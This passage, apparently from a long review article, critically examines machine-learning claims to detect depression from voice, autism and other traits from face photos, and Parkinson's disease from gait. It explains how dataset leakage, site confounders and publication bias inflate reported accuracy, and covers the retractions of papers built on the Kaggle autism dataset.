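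Kintsugi also released the model's scores for its validation and test participants, along with their questionnaire results. Outsiders can use these to check the accuracy figures and try other thresholds. They can't check the recordings for shortcuts the model may have learned, such as background noise, because Kintsugi is keeping the audio private to protect participants. In an online discussion, *How to un-normalized unquantized predictions*, a developer of the model acknowledged that it is hard to predict an exact questionnaire score from a 30-second clip and that model scores overlap heavily for people with similar questionnaire totals.

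Anyone can run the model on new recordings, which would be a much better test, but independent results are hard to find. *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights*, an outside developer's conversion of the model for phones and other small devices, includes some evaluation data, but its main purpose is to shrink the model rather than to test whether it detects depression in new groups of people.

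Sha and colleagues give the most sceptical assessment of the field as a whole. They judged that 12 of the 25 studies they reviewed had leakage or a high risk of it, usually because the same speakers were in both the training and test data. Some of these judgments are poorly supported. In two cases, the only stated reason is that the training and validation curves looked suspiciously similar.

They also tested models on 11 voice features from the Bridge2AI dataset, the source of the Parkinson's audit. About 100 of the roughly 775 people with a PHQ-9 result scored 10 or more. When no speaker was in both the training and test data, three standard classifiers had an average Youden's J between 0.01 and 0.08 for depression. A neural network that modelled the sound over time had a J of about zero. One of the classifiers was right 78% of the time, but it found only 14% of the depressed people.

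These results show how little some common methods can detect in a varied group of patients, but they don't contradict Kintsugi's. Sha and colleagues did not test Kintsugi's model, and they trained on far fewer people. Many of their participants also had voice or neurological disorders, which could hide a weak effect of depression on the voice. Their reported results come from participants reading a set passage aloud, not talking about their day. They found much the same when participants retold a story, but had no recordings of open conversation.

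## Autism and other traits from photographs of faces

The best-known dataset for detecting autism from faces has much weaker labels than depression questionnaires, which are imperfect but at least come from the person whose voice was recorded. In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism and photographs of other children from elsewhere on the internet. He posted them on Kaggle, a site for sharing machine-learning data. The most widely used version has 2,936 photographs, half labelled autistic and half not. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reports that at least 90 publications cite some version of the dataset.

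According to *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children* (Lu and Perkowski, 2021), Piosenka openly stated that he could not get photographs from institutions or other verifiable sources. His first version had 3,014 photographs, and the smaller version left out the obviously unsuitable ones.

The researchers typically took a neural network already trained on a large collection of images and trained it further on these faces. *Application of artificial intelligence in modern healthcare for diagnosis of autism* (Akter and colleagues) reported an accuracy of 90.67%. *Innovative Strategies for Early Autism Diagnosis* (Alam, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2024) reported 95% and listed five earlier results on the dataset, ranging from 68.5% to 92.3%. The same group later combined three networks and reported 99.6% in *Robust Autism Spectrum Disorder Screening Based on Facial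 Images (For Disability Diagnosis)* (Alam, Rashid and colleagues, 2025).

### What the labels mean

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour. *Empirical Study of Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis Using Facial Images* acknowledges that the photographs came with no clinical history. Nobody knows who the children are, and Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, told The Transmitter that without identifying each child there is no way to confirm whether any of them has autism. A child pictured on an autism website could be a patient's sibling or a stock photo model.

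Some of the controls may be autistic too, but probably few. These papers cite prevalences of 1 in 100 and 1 in 59, which would mean about 15 to 25 of the 1,468 controls are autistic. Many more of the "autistic" photographs could be mislabeled, and there is no way to estimate how many.

Random labelling errors would lower a model's score. If 10% of the children labelled autistic were not, a perfect autism detector would disagree with 5% of all the labels and score 95%. An accuracy of 99.6% would therefore require almost every label to be right and the diagnosis to be visible in almost every face. The network probably learned to recognise the kind of website each photograph came from, which is what the labels actually record.

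It could have done this in several ways. Websites differ in how they crop and compress pictures, and parents' snapshots on a support group's page may differ from pictures of children elsewhere in lighting, pose and expression. Bishop pointed out that all this variation would make real facial differences harder to detect. That is true when the variation is similar in both groups, but when it differs between them, a model can use it to tell the groups apart.

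Alam and colleagues' 2025 paper gives direct evidence of one such difference. It plots the brightness of the photographs, and the distributions differ between autistic children and controls. The paper suggests that this reflects slight differences in their faces, but lighting and cameras are a more likely cause. The plots don't prove that the networks used brightness. A better test would be to cover the faces and train a model on what is left, much as Liu and colleagues trained one on the silences in the Pitt corpus. Lu and Perkowski don't report such a test, and neither do the two papers by Alam and colleagues.

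Duplicates are another possible cause. If one copy of a photograph is in the training set and another is in the test set, a network can classify the second correctly by remembering the first. In a Kaggle dataset of supposed stroke patients, the statistician Adrian Barnett found pictures of Sylvester Stallone and other film stars, often with the same image repeated, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. Duplication in the autism dataset is plausible but unconfirmed. The 2025 paper states that no child appeared in both its training and test sets, but this is hard to guarantee without knowing the children's identities.

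### Tests on other children's photographs

The best evidence against the high scores comes from researchers who trained networks on the Kaggle photographs and tested them on other collections.

| Test photographs | Accuracy on Kaggle photographs | Accuracy on the other photographs | Score for one constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian children (Lu and Perkowski) | 82% | 54% | 50% |
| Frames from YouTube videos (Alam and colleagues, 2024) | 95% | about 49% | 50% |
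| Children in Bangladesh (Alam and colleagues, 2025) | 92–95% | below 80% | 60% |

The YouTube figure is an inference. The 2024 paper gives only an average score of 72% for the Kaggle and YouTube test sets, so if the network scored 95% on one, it must have scored 49% on the other. The 2025 paper gives 83% for the same type of network on the two sets combined. If that figure pools about 280 Kaggle photographs and 100 YouTube frames, the YouTube score again works out to about 49%.

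Lu and Perkowski's network classified 106 of 113 autistic East Asian children as autistic, but also 98 of 113 East Asian controls. They attributed the errors to race, because only 32 of the Kaggle photographs appeared to show East Asian children. The network had also misclassified six of the eight Black controls in its Kaggle test set. Race may well matter, but eight children is a very small sample, and Black children made up similar shares of the two Kaggle groups (4.0% of those labelled autistic and 4.6% of the rest). The network could also have failed on the new photographs because it relied on the style of the Kaggle ones, whatever the children's race.

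In another experiment, they combined the two datasets and trained a network to sort photographs into four classes, by autism label and by dataset (Kaggle or East Asian). Counting up its answers shows that it named the right dataset for 768 of 811 test photographs, or 95%, but got the autism label right for only 81%. The network could have recognised the datasets by race, by photographic style or by both.

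Lu and Perkowski also trained a network on the East Asian photographs alone and reported 95% accuracy. The labels for these photographs were far better, because the autistic children had clinical diagnoses. The children attended a rehabilitation centre in China, and their families had consented. But the controls came from kindergartens and schools, so the network could again have learned to recognise where a picture was taken. Even if the result were sound, it would not support the phone screening app that Lu and Perkowski propose. At a prevalence of 1 in 59, the network would flag about 85 of every 1,000 children, and only about 17 of those flagged would be autistic.

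The Bangladeshi photographs have the same weakness. Alam and colleagues photographed all 51 children with one model of phone, but the 31 autistic children came from an autism charity and the 20 controls from a school. Of the autistic children, 24 were boys, compared with only 10 of the controls. Labelling every boy autistic and every girl not autistic would therefore be right for 34 of the 51 children, or 67%.

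Combining networks trained on the Kaggle and YouTube photographs raised accuracy on the Bangladeshi children to 90.6%, which the paper presents as evidence that the method works on new populations. This was the best result from several combinations tried on the same 130 pictures, so it is probably too high. The paper also reports that three networks trained on YouTube frames each scored below 50% on these pictures, yet a weighted average of the three scored 82%. With each network below 50%, a simple majority vote couldn't be right more than three-quarters of the time. Weighting by confidence could in principle do better, but such a large gain is surprising.

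### The retractions

Kaggle had removed Piosenka's dataset by May 2022 for violating its terms of service. He then put the files on Google Drive, and other users posted copies. The pseudonymous blogger Smut Clyde reports in *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* that one copy had grown to 3,374 images. Papers using the dataset continued to appear, since free, labelled data makes them easy to produce.

In late 2025 two separate complaints led Springer Nature to the dataset. One came from the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, who had noticed "tortured phrases" (odd substitutes for standard technical terms) in a paper. The publisher concluded that the dataset was unreliable and that its creator had collected the images without ethical approval or consent. It searched its publications, announced 38 retractions, and decided to remove the text of all but one of these works from its websites. It had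 completed nearly all the retractions by March 2026, as Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026) reports.

Other publishers have responded unevenly:

- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) put expressions of concern on 25 articles. These warn readers about a paper without withdrawing it.
- PLOS retracted and removed two papers in December 2025.
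- Wiley had published three papers that used the dataset. It retracted two in 2023, but as part of an unrelated investigation.
- Elsevier has retracted some articles, but in April 2026 its journal *Heliyon* gave another only an expression of concern.
- JMIR Publications issued an expression of concern in January 2026.

Medical Brief also counted dozens of papers from other publishers that had no notice in March 2026. Peer reviewers could have caught the problem by reading the dataset's description, which several of the papers repeated. A Springer Nature spokesperson said the company's quality filters can't catch this kind of fault. Tim Kersjes, the company's head of research integrity, said editors and peer reviewers would pick it up when they evaluate a paper. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) reports that the data-governance researcher Felix Ritchie proposed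 a register of validated datasets, with journals refusing papers that use any others. This would stop similar cases but could also exclude honest work on new data.

In November 2026, two publishers were investigating similar studies that claimed to predict blood type from fingerprints. More than a dozen such papers have appeared since 2023, and they seem to rely on fingerprint images that never included the owners' blood types, according to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026).

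### Whether faces differ in autism

Autistic and non-autistic faces may still differ, despite the retractions. Gail Alvares, an autism researcher in Australia, told The Transmitter that the link between autism and facial features is a valid subject for research. The face and brain develop at around the same time before birth, so a difference in one might accompany a difference in the other. Lu and Perkowski cite several studies that took careful measurements. One found that the distances between points on the face differed between boys with and without autism, and another found that autistic children's faces were more asymmetrical, even compared with those of siblings. The sibling comparison is especially useful because it reduces differences in ancestry.

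These are average differences, and two groups can differ on average while most of their members overlap. Bishop and Alvares both say that facial features can't be used to diagnose autism. According to Alvares, research on the question needs a large, tightly controlled set of images, with consent and clinically confirmed diagnoses. The Kaggle dataset met none of these conditions, so the papers that used it aren't evidence for or against a difference.

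### Sexual orientation and self-presentation

Some claims about faces hold up on new data, but researchers still disagree about why. In *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* (2018), Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used 35,326 photographs from a US dating website. They labelled each person as gay or straight by the sex of the partners that person was looking for. This is much more reliable than labelling people by the website their photograph came from, but everyone in the sample was white and had chosen these pictures to attract a partner.

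Wang and Kosinski extracted features with a network designed to recognise faces, then trained a simple classifier on them. Shown one picture each of a gay man and a straight man, the classifier picked the gay man 81% of the time. Its accuracy for women was 71%. Human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women. Wang and Kosinski argued that the results fitted a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape, though they accepted that grooming could play a part.

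Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell gave a different explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018). They surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits, and found that straight women were more likely than lesbians to wear make-up and less likely to wear glasses. They could tell a lesbian from a straight woman 63% of the time by asking only about eyeshadow. Six more yes-or-no questions, about things like lipstick and hair length, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the network's 71%. They also suspected that gay and straight people hold the camera at different angles, which changes the apparent shape of the jaw and forehead.

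John Leuner then repeated the work for *A Replication Study* (2019) with 20,910 new photographs from dating websites. A similar network scored 68% for men and 77% for women, so the basic finding held, although this time women were easier to classify than men. Leuner also tested the rival explanations. The predictions stayed much the same when a person changed their make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angle, and head angle had no correlation with sexual orientation. This counts against the simplest versions of the critics' argument. But a model trained on faces blurred to little more than colour and brightness still scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Most of the network's advantage over chance could therefore be achieved without any detail of the face's shape.

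Leuner concluded that dating photographs contain a lot of information about sexual orientation, but left open how much comes from the shape of the face and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle. The prediction threatens privacy either way, because a government could use it to find gay people. But the claim about hormones depends on how much comes from face shape, and more dating photographs can't show that.

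Photographing everyone in the same way would be a better test, and Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang later did this for political views. For a 2024 paper in *American Psychologist*, they photographed 591 people with neutral expressions in a laboratory, controlling for self-presentation, head position and image quality. After they removed the effects of age, sex and ethnicity, the algorithm's predictions correlated with people's political views at 0.22. That is probably a real signal, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those views.

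### FaceAge

FaceAge estimates how old a person looks, on the theory that someone who looks older than their years may be in worse health. Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues introduced it in *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs* (2025). They trained it on 56,304 photographs of people aged 60 or over, taken from the film database IMDb and from Wikipedia and labelled with each person's actual age. They then applied it to 6,196 cancer patients at institutions in the Netherlands and the United States.

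This design avoids the main fault of the autism studies because the patients who died early and those who survived came from the same clinics and sat for the same kind of photograph. The clinics took the pictures as a routine part of treatment, before anyone knew how long each patient would live. The label is also easy to check, because it records whether a patient died.

Among patients of the same actual age, those who looked older died sooner. The table shows how much the risk of death at any given time rose for each extra ten years of apparent age, after adjustment for actual age and other factors.

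| Patients | Number | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Various cancers, Netherlands | 4,906 | 15% |
| Chest cancers, United States | 573 | 15% |
| Palliative care, United States | 717 | 12% |

Each of the three results is only moderately strong by itself, but they agree closely, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. They show that apparent age carries some information about survival that actual age does not. But a patient may look older because of weight loss, smoking or advanced cancer, all of which a doctor may already know about, so the results don't establish that FaceAge measures a "biological age".

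Bontempi and colleagues also asked clinicians to predict which palliative patients would be alive six months later. The AUC of their predictions rose from 0.74 to 0.80 when the clinicians had a risk score that included FaceAge. This tests usefulness more directly than most biomarker studies do, but it does not show that patients would receive better care.

Critics mainly object to the training photographs. Many show famous people, who are more likely than most patients to have had professional make-up, retouching or cosmetic surgery. The faces are also mostly white, so FaceAge could misjudge the ages of people from other groups, and an average result across all patients could hide this. The researchers who built FaceAge also tested it, and they called for larger studies before anyone relies on it.

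## Parkinson's disease from walking

Doctors grade a patient's walk as part of the standard examination for Parkinson's, so few people doubt that the disease shows in walking. It is much less certain that a model can recognise Parkinson's from the walk of someone without a diagnosis, although many papers report accuracies that suggest it can.

### What the sensors measure

*WearGait-PD* (Anderson, Eguren and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset of the same name that combines several kinds of sensor. One is a pressure walkway, a 16-foot mat with more than 18,000 half-inch-square sensors. It records where and when each foot lands, which is enough to calculate the length and timing of every step. Participants also wore insoles with 16 pressure sensors in each shoe, which show how the load moves across the foot, and 13 motion sensors strapped to the body, which record acceleration and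 rotation.

A phone contains similar motion sensors. But as *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson’s disease severity* (Sieberts, Schaff and colleagues, 2021) points out, phone apps can't directly measure most of the walking traits that are easy to interpret, such as step length and knee angle.

It is well established that, on average, people with Parkinson's walk more slowly, take shorter steps and vary more from one stride to the next. They also spend more time in double support, the part of each stride when both feet are on the ground. *Machine learning algorithms in spatiotemporal gait analysis can identify patients with Parkinson's* (Fernando, Pannu and colleagues) reports 24% more double support than in healthy people of the same age, and 6% fewer steps per minute. Some changes may start early. *Digital Gait Biomarkers for Parkinson's Disease* (2026) reports that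 in TREND, a study that followed 696 people over time, walking pace declined about four years before a diagnosis of Parkinson's.

Other conditions change walking in similar ways. Fernando and colleagues report a 53% increase in double support (when both feet are on the ground) for a slipped disc in the lower back, and a 10 to 14% drop in steps per minute for a narrowed spinal canal. A model that can tell Parkinson's patients from healthy people may therefore do much worse in a clinic, where most people with an unusual walk have a different condition.

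### A perfect score

Some published accuracies are close to perfect. *Detection and severity assessment of Parkinson's disease* reports 98.6% using data from pressure insoles. In a study of 32 patients and 88 controls, each wearing one motion sensor on the chest, Fernando and colleagues report 100% for three of their ten models.

The paper's own results contradict the 100% accuracy. The paper also reports each model's mean squared error when tested by leaving out one person at a time. If a model answers only 0 (healthy) or 1 (Parkinson's), that error is the share of wrong answers. The three "perfect" models had errors of 0.092, 0.108 and 0.125, which match 11, 13 and 15 mistakes among 120 people. They were therefore about 88 to 91% accurate on people they had not trained on, compared with 73% for calling everyone healthy. The 100% figure must come from testing the models on people they had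 trained on.

Fernando and colleagues recommend the model that made 15 mistakes, arguing that a higher error in this test means the model will generalise better. That is backwards, because the test measures how well a model does on people it has not seen. They also chose that model's features using all 120 people, so even its 88% accuracy may be too high. They acknowledge that their main limitation is a significant age difference between patients and controls.

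### Cutting one walk into many windows

The PhysioNet gait database, a popular public source, has recordings from 93 Parkinson's patients and 73 controls. They walked for about two minutes with eight force sensors under each foot, each taking 100 readings a second. *Digital Gait Biomarkers for Parkinson's Disease* cut these recordings into windows of 100 readings, each overlapping the next by half, partly to get more training examples. A two-minute walk yields 239 such windows, so 166 people walking once each would supply nearly 40,000.

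The extra windows help a model learn how one person's steps vary, but they add no information about how patients differ. They can also make a result look far more certain than it is. An accuracy of 80% on 40,000 independent examples would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the model tends to classify all of a person's windows correctly or all of them incorrectly, the sample is effectively 166 people and the margin is about six points.

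Overlapping windows also make a random split more damaging than it was for vowels. Each window shares its first half with the window before it and its second half with the window after it. If both neighbours of a test window are in the training set, the training set contains every reading in that window.

*Digital Gait Biomarkers for Parkinson's Disease* avoided this by keeping all of a person's windows on the same side of the split. Its best model had an average AUC of 0.940 over five random splits, each with about 25 people in the test set. The patients and controls were also close in age, averaging 66.3 and 64.1 years. This result is much more credible than the 100%, but the training and test sets came from the same database. According to *InceptoFormer* (2025), three research teams assembled that database using different tasks: walking on level ground, with rhythmic cues and on a treadmill.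 If the teams recruited patients and controls in different proportions, a model could score higher by recognising the task.

In *Robustness and Cross-Dataset Performance of Machine Learning Models in Parkinson’s Disease Diagnosis*, Chagas, Bucci and colleagues went further and tested their models on a second dataset, from 15 patients and 16 controls who had worn different insoles. They had trained the models on five-second windows from the PhysioNet database. The best model's accuracy was 80.96% in cross-validation on PhysioNet and 80.69% on the second dataset.

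The small drop in score is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it seems. Chagas and colleagues don't state whether they kept all of a person's windows in the same cross-validation fold. If they didn't, the 80.96% is inflated, and the model's true accuracy on new people from the first dataset could be lower than on the second. The second dataset has only 31 people, so its score has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The paper also doesn't give those people's ages, so age could explain part of the result.

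### When the site gives away the diagnosis

Putting all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set does not remove a confounder shared by everyone at a clinic. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) show how large this problem can be in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*. They used the walkway recordings in WearGait-PD, which were available for 133 of its 185 participants.

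| Site | Patients | Controls | Average age, patients | Average age, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Outpatient Center | 49 | 0 | 65.8 | – |
| Johns Hopkins Bayview | 0 | 49 | – | 78.9 |
| Veterans Affairs, Seattle | 16 | 19 | 70.3 | 67.8 |

Anyone who knows where a person walked can usually tell whether that person has Parkinson's. To see how well this works, imagine a model that knows only the site. It gives the highest score to everyone from the Outpatient Center, a middle score to everyone from Seattle and the lowest to everyone from Bayview. There are 65 × 68 = 4,420 pairs of a patient and a control:

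- The 49 Outpatient Center patients score higher than all 68 controls, which makes 3,332 correct pairs.
- The 16 Seattle patients score higher than the 49 Bayview controls, which makes another 784.
- The 16 Seattle patients tie with the 19 Seattle controls in 304 pairs, and each tie counts as half.

AUC = (3,332 + 784 + 152) / 4,420 ≈ 0.966

Sifat and colleagues ran this site baseline in cross-validation, keeping each participant's data together, and compared it with models that used 159 gait measures. The baseline scored slightly less than 0.966, probably because Seattle's score shifts a little between rounds of cross-validation, which turns some ties into errors.

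| Information used | People tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Site | All sites | 0.955 |
| Age and sex | All sites | 0.755 |
| Gait | All sites | 0.882 |
| Site, age, sex and gait | All sites | 0.950 |
| Gait | Seattle, after training in Seattle | 0.668 (0.477 to 0.836) |
| Gait | Seattle, after training on both Johns Hopkins sites | 0.576 (0.375 to 0.770) |

Knowing only the building gives a higher score than all 159 measures of gait.

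In every round of cross-validation, the training data included patients from the Outpatient Center and controls from Bayview. Any clue to the site could therefore help a model classify new people.

The gait measures do contain such clues. Sifat and colleagues trained a model to tell the Outpatient Center's patients from Seattle's, and it reached an AUC of 0.956. All of these people had Parkinson's, so the presence or absence of the disease can't explain the result. Age and sex alone gave 0.749. The patients at one site may also have had more advanced disease or been at a different point in their medication schedule, so the model may not have relied on differences in equipment alone. Among controls, gait measures distinguished Bayview's participants from Seattle's with an AUC of 0.883, but age and sex did nearly as well, at 0.848, because Bayview's controls were 11 years older on average.

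Anderson and colleagues had tried to prevent differences between sites. All three sites used the same equipment, software and protocol, and staff at each were trained on that equipment. Even so, the insole recordings lagged behind the walkway recordings by a different amount at each site, and Anderson and colleagues had to correct for it. Sifat and colleagues didn't use the insoles, but the varying delay shows that identical equipment can produce different data.

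Sifat and colleagues also shuffled the diagnoses within each site and retrained the model, and it still reached an average AUC of 0.867. Shuffling can't change anything at a site where everyone has the same diagnosis, so 98 of the 133 labels stayed correct. A model that detected Parkinson's would also do well on those 98 people. The experiment therefore shows that the two Johns Hopkins sites largely determine the overall score, but it doesn't show whether the model recognises the site or the disease.

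This kind of confounder is easy to miss. In an early version of their analysis, Sifat and colleagues treated the two Johns Hopkins locations as one site. Together the locations had 49 patients and 49 controls, and the AUC of the site baseline would have been only about 0.52. They noticed the error when they checked the dataset's official description, and discarded those results.

### Why the audit does not rule out a signal

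Seattle is the only site where a model can't score better by recognising the location, and only 35 people walked there. The interval of 0.477 to 0.836 includes both a useless test and a fairly good one. By a standard approximation, narrowing the margin to 0.05 either way would take about 220 patients and 220 controls from one site. The model also had little to learn from, because each round of training used about 28 people and 159 measures. A larger study might find a signal that this one could not.

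The transfer test was also unfavourable to gait because of the participants' ages. In the training data from Johns Hopkins, controls were on average 13 years older than patients. People tend to slow down with age, so the model may have learned to treat some signs of old age as signs of health. That would make it less accurate in Seattle, where the patients were slightly older than the controls.

Adding gait to a model that already had site, age and sex changed the AUC by −0.0002, with an interval from −0.0020 to 0.0011. This narrow interval is weak evidence that gait adds nothing, because site already puts all but 304 of the 4,420 pairs in the right order, which leaves little room for improvement. Even if gait ranked the Seattle pairs with an AUC of 0.668, the overall AUC would rise by only about 0.012.

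Sifat and colleagues repeated the tests on recordings of the same people walking in a hurry. The AUC was 0.835 across all sites, 0.506 within Seattle and 0.487 in the transfer test. These lower scores make a strong signal in this dataset less likely, but they aren't independent confirmation because they come from nearly the same small group. Sifat and colleagues conclude only that the dataset can't separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the site.

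According to the FDA's catalogue entry, *WearGait-PD* is meant for testing algorithms that calculate gait measures and for exploring how gait relates to Parkinson's. The dataset's creators had not claimed that it could diagnose anyone, so its limits for diagnosis are not their fault. A comparison of two ways of measuring the same step can be sound even if every patient comes from one building.

But other researchers have used the data for diagnosis. In *Multi-Task Wearable Parkinson’s Disease Detection with a Pretrained Spatio-Temporal Graph Encoder*, Herath, Madusanka and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from sensors worn by 181 participants. Their main model had an AUC of 0.842, and a random forest reached 0.898. Their many precautions included keeping each person's data together and using separate data to decide when to stop training. They also noticed that controls were almost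 eight years older than patients, although the dataset's title calls the controls "age-matched". Performance held up when they compared 57 patients with 57 controls of similar age.

But Herath and colleagues describe the data as coming from a single site, and their paper has no site baseline. Matching by age would not have removed the site difference, since a 70-year-old patient from the Outpatient Center and a 70-year-old control from Bayview still walked in different places. The paper's scores may include a real signal, but nobody can tell how much until someone repeats the analysis accounting for site.

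### A contest with hidden answers

The Parkinson's Disease Digital Biomarker DREAM Challenge, an open competition that Sieberts and colleagues describe, kept its test answers secret so that nobody could tune a model to them. It used walking data from mPower, the phone-app study, in which phones recorded participants' movement as they walked 20 steps in a straight line, turned around and stood still for 30 seconds.

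The organisers gave teams sensor data and diagnoses for 660 patients and 2,155 controls. For another 614 patients and 1,370 controls, they released the sensor data but withheld the diagnoses, ages and all other personal details. Teams submitted features calculated from the recordings, and the organisers used the same set of algorithms to turn every team's features into predictions. Each team could enter at most twice, so nobody could improve a score by trial and error.

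The organisers also addressed the age gap in mPower by scoring the entries on only 89 people (21 patients and 68 controls), chosen to reduce differences in age and enrolment date. Enrolment date mattered because the first version of the app also asked people to walk 20 steps back, and later versions did not.

A baseline that used only age and sex had an AUC of 0.627. The best of the 36 entries reached 0.868. In all, 14 entries beat the baseline, but only two did so by a statistically significant margin. The other 22 did no better than the baseline, even though the organisers had made age and sex available to the algorithms for every entry. Those teams' walking features therefore did not improve the predictions, and in some cases probably made them worse.

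This result is sobering for the field, but it is good evidence that phone recordings of walking contain some sign of Parkinson's. The winning score has a margin of error of about 0.10. Luck probably helped, since it was the best of 36 scores, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 0.24 over the baseline. For comparison, Fernando and colleagues cite an earlier phone study by Arora and colleagues that reported a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 97.5%.

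Two findings raise doubts about what the best models had learned. Their predictions did not differ between walks just before and just after a dose of medication, even for patients whose symptoms are known to fluctuate. Predictions based on how badly Parkinson's was affecting someone's walk should have differed, though predictions based on more lasting features of the disease might not have. Among people aged 75 and over, the age-and-sex baseline beat all 14 leading entries. That group was small, but older people would most need such a test.

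Patients had also recorded more walks than controls, so the number of recordings was a clue to the diagnosis. The organisers reduced the influence of this number by taking the median of each feature across a person's walks. This may not remove the clue entirely, because a median of many walks varies less than a median of a few.

The competition also included tests of symptom severity, using wrist sensors worn by patients in a clinic. For slowness of movement, the best entry scored 0.950 on a measure that summarises precision and sensitivity across all thresholds, where guessing would give 0.266. But a baseline that used only details such as the task, the device and the site scored 0.813. Some tasks produced far more slow movements than others, so the task alone was very informative.

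### Hidden tests from several clinics

Hiding the answers stops teams from tuning their models to the test data, but it doesn't remove confounders. If organisers had hidden the diagnoses of a random third of the people in WearGait-PD, a model that recognised the site could have won the contest. Organisers also need to get the test data from somewhere else or balance them, as the DREAM organisers did for age.

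Later contests have had mixed results. *Crowdsourcing and machine learning contests in Parkinson's disease research* lists a 2023 contest on freezing of gait, a symptom in which patients suddenly can't step forward. It attracted 1,379 teams and produced an algorithm that the review considers useful in the real world. The review rates a 2020 contest on symptoms at home as only a proof of concept. *Developing better digital health measures of Parkinson's disease using free living data* describes a contest on symptoms at home in which 42 teams used wrist sensors to track tremor, involuntary movements and the effects of medication. The best models beat the baselines for all three and worked in a subset of patients whom trained clinicians had rated. Tracking symptoms in people with a known diagnosis avoids the problem of controls who come from a different source than the patients.

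The MoCha 2026 challenge used a hidden test set from multiple sites. *More Motion Is Not Always Better Motion* (2026) describes an entry that used three-dimensional body models to grade how impaired people's walking was, from 0 to 3. To prepare for unfamiliar clinics, its developers trained on three of four patient groups and tested on the fourth, holding out each group in turn. Only two of the groups included grade 3, so they left that grade out of the score for these practice tests. WearGait-PD doesn't allow the same check for diagnosis, because holding out either Johns Hopkins site would leave only patients or only controls to test.

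## Why small studies report the highest accuracy

A reader of a single paper usually can't tell how many models the researchers tried, or how many other teams got poor results and never published them. But these habits inflate the scores of small studies more than those of large ones, so across the literature, reported accuracy should fall as study size grows.

### Accuracy against sample size

Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022), in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, looked for this pattern in research on speech and dementia. They pooled 77 studies from three earlier reviews and analysed 59 models that separated healthy people from people with Alzheimer's or another cognitive impairment. When a paper reported several models, they used the most accurate one. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

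accuracy = 1.02 − 0.04 × log(sample size) − 0.09 (only for impairments other than Alzheimer's)

If the logarithm is natural, reported accuracy falls by about three percentage points with each doubling of the sample. The line predicts 88% for an Alzheimer's study of 30 people and 79% for a study of 300. The slope is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

If published results were unbiased, average accuracy should rise with sample size and then level off, because a model that learns from more people should do at least as well as before. Small studies would vary more, with some well below the average and others well above it. Instead, reported accuracy falls as samples grow, and Berisha and colleagues cite the same pattern in a survey of more than 200 brain-scan studies and in research on autism.

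They blame overfitting and publication bias. Overfitting here means reusing the same small dataset to choose features and settings until the score looks good, which is how random numbers appeared to detect Parkinson's. They measured neither cause, and there is another possible explanation. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025), a paper on detecting publication bias, warns that small and large studies may include different people. A small study might compare obviously ill patients from one clinic with healthy volunteers, while a large one includes milder cases from several clinics. Accuracy would then fall as sample size grew, even if every study were published. The regression adjusts for the difference between Alzheimer's and other impairments, but not for how ill the patients were.

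Using each paper's best model probably also made the slope steeper, because the best of several noisy scores is more inflated when the sample is small. This inflation is still a reason to distrust the headline figures, but it can happen without any team hiding a result.

### Twenty careful teams

Publication bias can produce high scores even if no researcher makes a mistake. Suppose twenty teams each have a model with a true accuracy of 70%. Each team tests its model once, on its own random sample of *n* people, and only the team with the best score publishes.

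The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). The highest of twenty values from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so

expected published accuracy ≈ 0.70 + 1.87 × √(0.21 / n).

| People in each test | Expected published accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | 86% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 300 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 73% |

The bell curve is an approximation, and an exact calculation for 30 people gives about 85%. The models are equally good in every row, so selection causes the whole decline.

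It is extreme to assume that only one team in twenty publishes, but a milder rule, under which every team that scores at least 80% publishes, has a similar effect. With 30 test subjects, a model with a true accuracy of 70% scores that high about 16% of the time. About three of the twenty teams would publish, and their papers would seem to confirm one another. With 1,000 test subjects, practically no team would score 80%.

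The example also assumes that the teams test different people. If they shared a dataset, chance would affect their scores in similar ways, so the scores would differ less and the highest would stand out less. But if the shared test set happened to be easy, all of their scores would be too high.

### Working back from the published scores

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, turned this reasoning into a model of a whole field, which they use to estimate what accuracy would be without the bias. They assume that a team with a sample of size *n* gets an accuracy of

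y = A + αn^β + noise.

- *A* is the ceiling, the accuracy that models in the field would approach with unlimited data.
- *α* and *β* are both negative. Together they set how far accuracy falls short of the ceiling in small samples and how quickly the gap closes as samples grow.
- The noise follows a bell curve with a mean of ζ/√n and a standard deviation of c/√n. The mean represents overfitting, which pushes scores up, and the spread represents luck.
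- A team publishes only if *y* reaches a threshold, *γ*, which is lower for larger studies.

One of their simulations uses A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.50. The table applies these values to two sample sizes, with illustrative publication thresholds of 80% for the small studies and 75% for the large ones.

| Average accuracy | 30 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| True | 69% | 77% |
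| With overfitting | 77% | 79% |
| With overfitting, published studies only | 86% | 79% |

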